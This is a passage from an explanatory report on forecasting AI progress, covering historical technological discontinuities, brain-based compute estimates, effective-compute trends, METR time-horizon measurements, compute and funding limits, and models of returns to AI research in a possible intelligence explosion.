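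AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives results for 38 trends. Twenty of them had jumps of more than ten years' progress, 88 in all. Many of these jumps occurred in data too sparse or irregular to show a clear trend beforehand, so AI Impacts judged which ones were "robust", meaning clear departures from an established trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of at least 100 years' progress, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

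| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
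| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

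*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how some of these jumps grew out of steady progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't speed up Atlantic crossings until they could fly the whole distance. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest ships. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not from Atlantic crossings alone.

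The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers chose for the earlier trend. They normally assumed linear or exponential growth, which makes the *Great Eastern* a jump of about 400 years. But the size of warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and on that curve the jump is only 11 to 13 years. The hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

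Some breaks also started a faster trend. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The doubling time for book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. Changes like these matter more to a long forecast than a single jump, because their effect keeps growing.

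AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For AlexNet, though, the earlier trend consisted of only two years of results.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look rare in fast-moving fields. If computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, a ten-year jump is a 54-fold improvement, and a 100-year jump is about a 2 × 10¹⁷-fold improvement. A sudden tenfold improvement in AI chips would greatly affect AI development, but the survey would not count it.

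### Whether famous trends are just the survivors

A sceptic can object that people know Moore's law only because it lasted. Among thousands of measures of progress, a few will follow a straight line for decades by luck, and those become famous. If so, their past regularity is poor evidence that they will continue.

The best evidence that the success of extrapolation does not depend on a few famous cases comes from tests on many technologies at once. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, whether or not its trend was regular. Farmer and Lafond's series include several breaks in trend, and the measured errors include the forecasts that missed them. Trends were still useful for forecasting across the whole sample.

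But these samples are selective too. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database they all used comes from published cost curves and is not representative. People are more likely to publish a curve for a product that is getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They chose which to drop using the full series, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware.

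The results therefore apply best to technologies with a well-established record of improvement, such as computer chips. The sceptic's objection still holds for a forecaster who looks through a hundred AI benchmarks and extends the one with the straightest line.

AI Impacts' sample is biased the other way, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. They regard 32% as an upper limit for trends in general. A LessWrong post, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. The post's author supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would put the share at 8%. Large jumps are uncommon in a typical trend, but a forecaster who follows dozens of trends should expect some.

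### What the tests leave out

Nearly all the hindcasts concern the cost of a product that stays much the same, such as a tonne of ethylene or a watt of solar capacity, so they are better evidence for extrapolating the price of computing than the ability of AI systems. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of human-level AI have no comparable record, because too few have reached their predicted dates. AI benchmarks also tend to become too easy within about two years of release, which leaves little data for a hindcast. Even the trend in AI time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has only a short record of forecasts to check.

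The cost series are longer, but Nagy and colleagues used none longer than 39 years. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less, because studies of computing over longer periods find superexponential growth.

The series also end before AI contributed much to research. If AI speeds up technological progress, a forecaster who estimates drift by averaging past changes will notice the increase only slowly. For example, if the rate of improvement suddenly doubled, an average over the last 15 years would be only 20% higher after three years. A five-year average would be 60% higher, but random shocks would make it vary about 1.7 times as much as the 15-year average.

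## From computing inputs to AI capabilities

Premise 3 of the forecasting argument is that computing power and better algorithms drive AI ability. Hardly anyone doubts that both have helped, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how much ability a given amount of extra computing adds. Some forecasters have based that estimate on the human brain and others on the growth of neural networks. Some now skip the inputs and extrapolate ability directly.

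### Chess and the choice of scale

How much ability improves with more computing depends on the unit used to measure ability. One estimate that Grace collected is that a chess program gains 60 Elo points each time its speed doubles. At that rate, a program on a computer 1,000 times as fast examines 1,000 times as many positions but gains only about 600 points, which gives it odds of about 32 to 1 against the slower version.

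Felten's argument against an intelligence explosion, in his post for Princeton CITP, assumes that a machine's performance at designing machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = k log I

Felten sees similar diminishing returns in medicine, where each doubling of computing power helps researchers find drugs and assess treatments, but health improves slowly. He doesn't claim to know whether machine design works the same way, but he thinks it "very plausible".

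His conclusion depends on what "performance at designing machines" means. Felten takes it to be the amount of intelligence added per year. If it is the percentage added per year, the same logarithm gives

(1/I) dI/dt = k log I

Log I then grows exponentially, so intelligence follows a double exponential like Kurzweil's. We can't tell from chess ratings which interpretation is right, because chess programs don't design their successors.

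Kurzweil accepted that some gains are linear. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he noted that chess programs were gaining about 45 rating points a year and predicted that one would beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. A steady gain was enough because the range of human skill is limited and the best human players were hardly improving. At 50 points a year, a program gains 2,000 points in forty years, enough to go from the level of a weak club player to far above the champion's. It would then be a 100,000-to-1 favorite against the original version.

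General ability is harder to measure than chess ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. He finds no such scale for AI. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting events, such as AI defeating a champion or completing a particular kind of task, and most of the methods below try to do that.

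### The human brain as a yardstick

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out an exchange rate from the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains, the human retina sends the brain about a million signals that report edges and motion, refreshed ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

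1 million × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the human brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, by scaling up from the retina, which is about 100,000 times smaller. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and reached a few per cent of that speed. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He also argued that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better hardware, which would mean that human-level AI arrives at roughly the same time.

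Scaling up from the retina assumes that the rest of the brain does similar work per gram. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, a later essay with the same calculation, calls this "a risky extrapolation". In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress. He asked whether the median researcher's computer determines how fast AI progresses. If so, one could speed up AI greatly by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. AI companies have since done something close to this, concentrating enormous computing power in a few teams, and progress has been fast. Moravec said that human intuition also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge, so he did not think fast hardware was sufficient.

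Moravec's hardware forecast came true. By 2023, the RTX 4090 graphics card had passed his figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second, at least in low-precision arithmetic. But his forecast covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. By common estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second would need more than 6,000 years to perform that many.

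Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Contrary to his prediction, $1,000 did not buy that much computing power in 2023. His prediction of human-level AI by 2029 could still come true, and several forecasters now expect it sooner. If it does, the price of brain-equivalent hardware will not be the reason, because developers got their computing power mainly by spending far more than $1,000.

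In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimates range from 10²⁴ to about 10⁴¹ operations. For the low figure, she assumed that an AI learns as efficiently as a child and that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second over 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The high figure applies if training has to repeat the work of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to cases in between, in which developers train a roughly brain-sized network on as much data as the scaling of existing networks suggests it would need. She combined her estimates with forecasts of chip prices, algorithms and spending to reach a median date of about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

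The largest training runs passed the child-based figure around 2022 without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was too low for the methods of the time. Many forecasters now think Cotra's date looks late. One reason is that Cotra assumed better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result only every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years would reduce the compute needed about fivefold between 2020 and 2026, while the estimate for language models of 2.7-fold a year implies a reduction of nearly 400-fold.

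In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected more broadly that the computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine built on different principles would need. The record partly supports him, since three brain-based forecasts differ by a factor of 100 on the computation needed to run a mind and by 17 powers of ten on the computation needed to train one.

| Forecast | Figure | Date inferred | Position in December 2026 |
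|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match the brain | Cheap machines in the 2020s | Reached by 2023 in low-precision arithmetic |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 hardware in about 2023, human-level AI by 2029 | Hardware about 40-fold short, 2029 still open |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations to train | About 2050 | Low end passed around 2022, date looks late |

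### Effective compute

Most of the recent forecasts estimate how much more capable neural networks become as developers train them with more computing power and better methods, without using the brain as a reference. They combine these inputs into effective compute, which is the product of computing power per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, multiply average rates for the past decade. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold:

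1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to tenfold a year. Chips and spending alone give 3.75-fold growth, which agrees with the observed growth of about fourfold a year in the compute used for the largest training runs. The chip factor also matches the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, chips, the best-documented factor, account for 17% of the growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%.

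The algorithmic factor is the most uncertain. Genewein and colleagues support their 3-fold estimate partly with the studies of image classifiers, whose estimates were lower, at 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold. In the table, only the algorithmic factor varies, while chips and spending stay fixed.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (only gains that don't depend on scale) | 4.1-fold | 1,100-fold |
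| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's weighted average) | 9.4-fold | 72,000-fold |
| 3-fold (Genewein and colleagues) | 11-fold | 180,000-fold |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 38 tests) | 22.5-fold | 5.8 million-fold |

Multiplying is correct only if the factors don't overlap. For example, if transformers save more compute at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the measured algorithmic gain comes from the growth of training runs. A forecaster who multiplies that gain by the growth in compute counts that growth twice. The error isn't visible while both trends continue, but the forecast will be much too high if training runs stop growing.

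Number formats can cause a similar error. A hardware series that counts operations regardless of format records a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic as an improvement in the chip. An algorithmic series based on the cost of reaching a fixed test score may record the same switch as a better method, unless it removes the hardware gain using a price series for the same format. A series that includes distilled models can also count gains from the larger model's computing power as algorithmic progress.

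Even a correct total for computing inputs isn't enough to predict AI capabilities. Genewein and colleagues calculate that another decade of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to turn each AI instance that can run today into more instances than there are people. But they add that frontier capabilities might grow linearly or exponentially with those resources, or anywhere in between. More copies of today's AI would be immensely useful for work it can already do, but might help little with other tasks.

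### How METR measures time horizons

METR avoids the conversion by measuring AI ability in working time. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the version with 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering.

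METR gives each task to several engineers, typically about four, and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks, it had too few valid successes and used an expert's value instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits a curve to the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

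log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is zero when p is one-half, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). GPT-4's time horizon is about four minutes. The time horizon does not depend on how long the AI itself takes.

This equation has the same form as the Elo formula. If β is the same for every model, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on any given task by a fixed factor, just as each extra 100 Elo points does in chess. Exponential growth in the time horizon is therefore equivalent to linear growth in the ability score, α. Linear progress in chess and METR's exponential trend may be the same kind of progress measured in different units.

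In March 2025 METR reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Checking the extrapolation

Twenty months later, in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows where different doubling times would have led from one hour in March 2025. The two rates in days come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026.

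| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | First report, models since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 196.5 days | January 2026 revision, models since 2019 | 9 hours |
| 131 days | January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 25 hours |
| 4 months | Round figure | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 47 hours |
| – | Reported in November 2026 | 27 hours |

Extrapolating the trend since 2023 gave almost exactly the right horizon, while extrapolating the long-run trend gave one nearly four times too low. The horizon rose from one hour to 27, doubling every 4.2 months on average, and the latest doubling time is shorter, at 3.6 months. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between. Still, warnings in 2025 that the seven-month trend would soon flatten were wrong about the measured horizon.

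Expert judgement also did well. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year as her median, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then called her forecast much too conservative, but November's 27 hours is close to her original median. One surprising measurement was a poor reason to abandon a forecast based on years of data, especially as the 95% interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

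The intervals are this wide because METR ran out of hard tasks. Its January revision already had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and a test that a model nearly always passes can't show how good the model is. In April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete for this reason. METR stopped adding models to the old chart in May and built harder tasks.

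Errors in the human times threaten the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeats the analysis with those times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not change the growth rate unless it affected short and long tasks differently, as it would if METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether it did.

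Equal steps on the chart also don't mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's equation with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This mainly affects the older models on the chart. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, without converting it to time, the rescaled results lay almost exactly on METR's trend. But they warn that the curve may have new flat or steep stretches at longer task lengths, which would make the trend on the chart speed up or slow down even if ability kept improving at the same pace.

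Another argument is that the trend must eventually steepen. An AI able to complete any project that people can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If AI gets that far, the horizon has to grow superexponentially at some stage. The data so far give little indication of when, and forecasts that include this effect depend heavily on the timing.

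### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR lists ways in which its tasks are easier than ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several of them. Every task must be one that a program can score, which leaves little room for judgement about what a good result is. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because models that fail the simplified tasks would surely fail the real ones, and fewer and fewer models fail the simplified tasks.

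Using AI companies' data on their own research, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI met the stricter standard of 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast.

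OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's equation to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. This estimate uses only four numbers, but it suggests that the horizon on real research tasks is about one-twelfth as long as on METR's tasks and growing nearly as fast. At that rate, ability on real research tasks is about a year and a half behind.

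Reliability has improved less. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which fits Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than forecast. Both values are well outside the range of the data, so they are only a rough check. Success varies with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

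There is less evidence outside research. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its general index of AI ability, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. An Epoch AI study found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Models may be improving more slowly at work without checkable answers, although Kinniment and colleagues report gains on METR's hard-to-score tasks too.

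### If computing power grows more slowly

Extending the time horizon directly hides an assumption about inputs, because the trend arose while computing power was growing about fourfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if that growth slowed. With Y as the time horizon, C as training compute, E as the compute that developers use for experiments and A as algorithmic efficiency, they start from

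Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. The second makes experiments the source of better algorithms, and a positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. When E grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times that rate. If experiments and training each take a fixed share of total compute, the growth rates are related by

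growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because time horizons and compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2018 or 2019. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizons take twice as long to double.

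Their estimates also relate the time horizon to effective compute. OpenAI's total compute and the time horizon both grew about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months, and their estimate of algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year. Together these imply an exponent γ of about 0.49. The time horizon therefore grows roughly with the square root of effective compute, so doubling the horizon takes about four times as much effective compute.

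To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test, and 95% after correcting for how the developers divided compute between model size and training text. Time horizon levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

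The forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. The 50% horizon would then reach one month of work in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability the delay would be longer, at seven years, because more of the growth would have to come after the slowdown.

The model's dates are outdated because it was fitted to a seven-month doubling time, and a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 is well ahead of that trend. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is only 2.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, public models would reach a month-long horizon around September 2027. If compute growth halved today and the doubling time rose to 7.2 months, they would reach it in mid-2028, still earlier than the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for no slowdown.

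The speed-up also does not fit the model, in which the time horizon can grow faster only when compute does. The model leaves out researchers, human or artificial, as a limit on algorithmic progress. METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. Naam cites a different analysis, by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. If METR is right, slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities less than the model predicts, because AI would make up some of the lost progress.

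### Limits on power, chips and money

METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, Infobae reports, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in the conclusion. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that electricity and chip production would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. At the old pace of fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach that size around the end of 2029, so power and chips seemed to permit that pace for most of the decade but not much longer.

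The memory shortage of 2026 has made chips the more immediate concern. TrendForce's forecasts imply that large cloud companies will spend about 9% less in 2027 on everything except memory. If chips provide 49% more computing power per dollar, these companies would still buy about 1.36 times as much computing power as in 2026. The installed stock would grow faster than purchases, because most of it is recent and would keep running. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slowing the stock's annual growth from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about 5.5 months. Leading developers could avoid some of this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, or by moving chips from serving customers to training.

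Over a longer period, money is the firmest limit. If spending on the largest training run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten. Without growth in spending, Genewein and colleagues' other two factors would still raise effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. By the square-root rule, the time horizon would then double every 11 months. Progress could be even slower, because some of the algorithmic gain depends on larger training runs and developers would also have less compute for experiments to improve algorithms.

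## Whether steady trends imply a takeoff

If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, it will grow tenfold in the year AI becomes able to do research and tenfold again the year after. AI will advance faster after that only if the growth rate rises, which is premise 4.

Steady growth can still produce a fast takeoff if the required increase in effective compute is small enough. Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks. If that required 1,000 times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth would get there in three years without any feedback. But nobody has measured the required increase, and past growth rates contain no information about it.

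### Grace's estimate of the length of a takeoff

Grace wrote that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might also take six months to five years.

Grace treats an explosion as roughly one doubling. At a constant pace of six months to five years per doubling, ten doublings would take 5 to 50 years. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, even infinitely many would take only twice as long as the first, or 1 to 10 years. Grace's range is therefore about right if feedback is very strong, but much too short if there is none.

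She offered it as a first guess and warned that AI researchers could be more productive than human ones. She also thought the relationship between research input and results would be a better guide than the speed of progress alone, because an intelligence explosion would change the input. But input is hard to measure. Even when one person writes a chess program, we may not know how many hours they spent on it or how many ideas came from other people, so nearly all her data are on results.

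### The research equation

Economists relate results to input with this equation:

dA/dt = cR^a A^b

Here A is the level of technology, R is research input and c is a constant. For AI, A can stand for software efficiency and R for the number of researchers. If a is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some duplicate each other's work. If b is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so the same amount of research raises A by a smaller percentage as A grows.

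Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cR^a/A^(1−b). If R grows at a steady continuous rate n, the top of this fraction grows at rate an, and the bottom grows at 1 − b times the growth rate of A. The fraction settles where the two are equal:

growth of A = an/(1 − b)

The returns to research, r, are the ratio of the two growth rates:

r = a/(1 − b) = growth of A ÷ growth of R

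Forecasters can estimate r this way without knowing a or b separately.

Now suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

dA/dt ∝ A^(a+b)

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(a+b−1), so it rises with A if a + b exceeds 1, which is the same condition as r exceeding 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that growth could become hyperbolic in that case. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

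Whether the equation predicts an explosion can depend on whether a forecaster measures research input by staff or by compute. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If input grows 2.5-fold a year, r is ln 3/ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If input grows fourfold, r is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.8. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies grows 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year, close to the first rate. Compute in the largest training runs grows at the second.

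The next table shows what these values of r would mean if b is 0.5 and efficiency is tripling yearly when AI takes over the research.

| Time taken | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings of efficiency | 9.1 years | 6.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Next ten | 18 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Next ten | 36 years | 6.3 years | 1.1 years |

With an r of 1.2, efficiency reaches infinity after about nine years, but the difference from the other cases is modest at first. After three years, efficiency would be growing 5.2-fold a year with an r of 1.2 and 2.3-fold with an r of 0.8. Both rates are within the range of estimates for current growth. How fast efficiency accelerates also depends on b. If b were 0.8, efficiency would reach infinity in 23 years with the same r of 1.2.

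The table leaves out a jump in research input that could matter more than r. Once AI can do the research, a company's chips may be able to run far more AI researchers than the company has staff. With an r of 0.8 and an a of 0.4, a sudden 100-fold rise in research input would make progress 6.3 times as fast. Progress would then gradually slow, but efficiency would rise 100-million-fold before the pace returned to its old level. So even if r is below 1 and the acceleration can't sustain itself, there could still be a very large burst of progress.

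### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity by dividing growth rates by the number of effective researchers, calculated as research spending divided by researchers' wages. It found that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

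Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion, though sceptics often cite these results as evidence against one. It shows that b is below 1, which r already takes into account. Chip density doubled about every two years, a continuous growth rate of 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold over some four decades, or about 7% a year. Moore's law therefore has an r of about 5, even though each researcher contributed less and less. Chip density grew without exploding because chips were not doing the research.

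For the whole US economy, the estimates imply an average r of about one-third, far below the threshold, although one technology in the same study is far above it. The question for AI is whether software is more like that technology or the economy as a whole.

### Estimates for software

Tadepalli lists published estimates of r for software. Eth and Davidson, who compared doubling times in several areas with the growth of research input, give only a range.

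| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

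Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates also share weaknesses, so their rough agreement is not strong evidence. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the underlying data and assumptions shakier than most people realise. For example, a count of one company's staff leaves out the university research the company uses, and a count of computer vision papers leaves out ideas from other fields. The true r is higher than estimated if the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster.

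The two growth rates may also come from different periods. Tadepalli combines staff growth since late 2022 with a price trend from April 2024 to November 2025. The ratio of the two rates equals r only after growth has settled, and software progress takes time to respond to a hiring boom. If software progress was still catching up with the hiring, his estimate of r is too low.

The choice of efficiency series matters even more, accounting for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's calculations about whether an explosion occurs. In a series that includes only the gains that do not depend on scale, efficiency has grown by about 9% a year, and r falls to 0.1. These may be the relevant gains for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, since training runs could not keep growing.

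A forum post, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, tries to separate the contributions of labour and compute. It starts from algorithms improving 3- to 4-fold a year while labour grows 1.6-fold and compute fourfold. The post's guess is that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute, which leaves 0.6 for labour if the two add up to 1. Combined input then grows 2.3-fold a year, and algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year gives an r of 1.5.

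But if AI multiplies only the labour, the effective value is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9, which is too low for an explosion. If better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, both inputs grow and the full 1.5 applies. The data are the same in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether experiments will need less compute.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. In their model of compute slowdowns, Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experiments improve algorithms, which they acknowledge is contestable. Under this assumption, extra researchers make no difference and a takeoff from software alone is impossible.

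Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a less extreme case with a formula that economists use for inputs that partly replace each other. With K as compute for experiments and L as cognitive labour, both set to 1 today,

pace of progress = (wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero as L grows, and the pace cannot exceed w^(1/ρ) while K stays at 1. If ρ is −0.2 and the weights are equal, the limit is 2⁵, or 32 times today's pace, close to Forethought's figure of about 30. At 30 times today's pace, efficiency that now triples in a year would triple in 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. This bottleneck would therefore prevent a singularity but still allow a very fast takeoff.

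The limit is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights, it is 4 times today's pace if ρ is −0.5 and 1,024 times if ρ is −0.1. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. The author found this compelling and moved towards values of ρ closer to zero.

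The author thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Efficient software lets a company run more small experiments, but it can never run many at the largest scale, because each uses a large share of its chips. This version of the objection fits the evidence that transformers and some other advances help most at large scale, since small experiments would understate their value. Under this version, AI could still speed up research by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, though nobody knows how well that can work.

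### Efficiency and capability

Even if they can run enough experiments, a large number of AI researchers could get stuck on tasks that none of them can do. The basic research equation leaves this out because it treats enough weak researchers as equivalent to a strong one. Tadepalli considers that equivalence implausible, since no number of first-year students would match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks.

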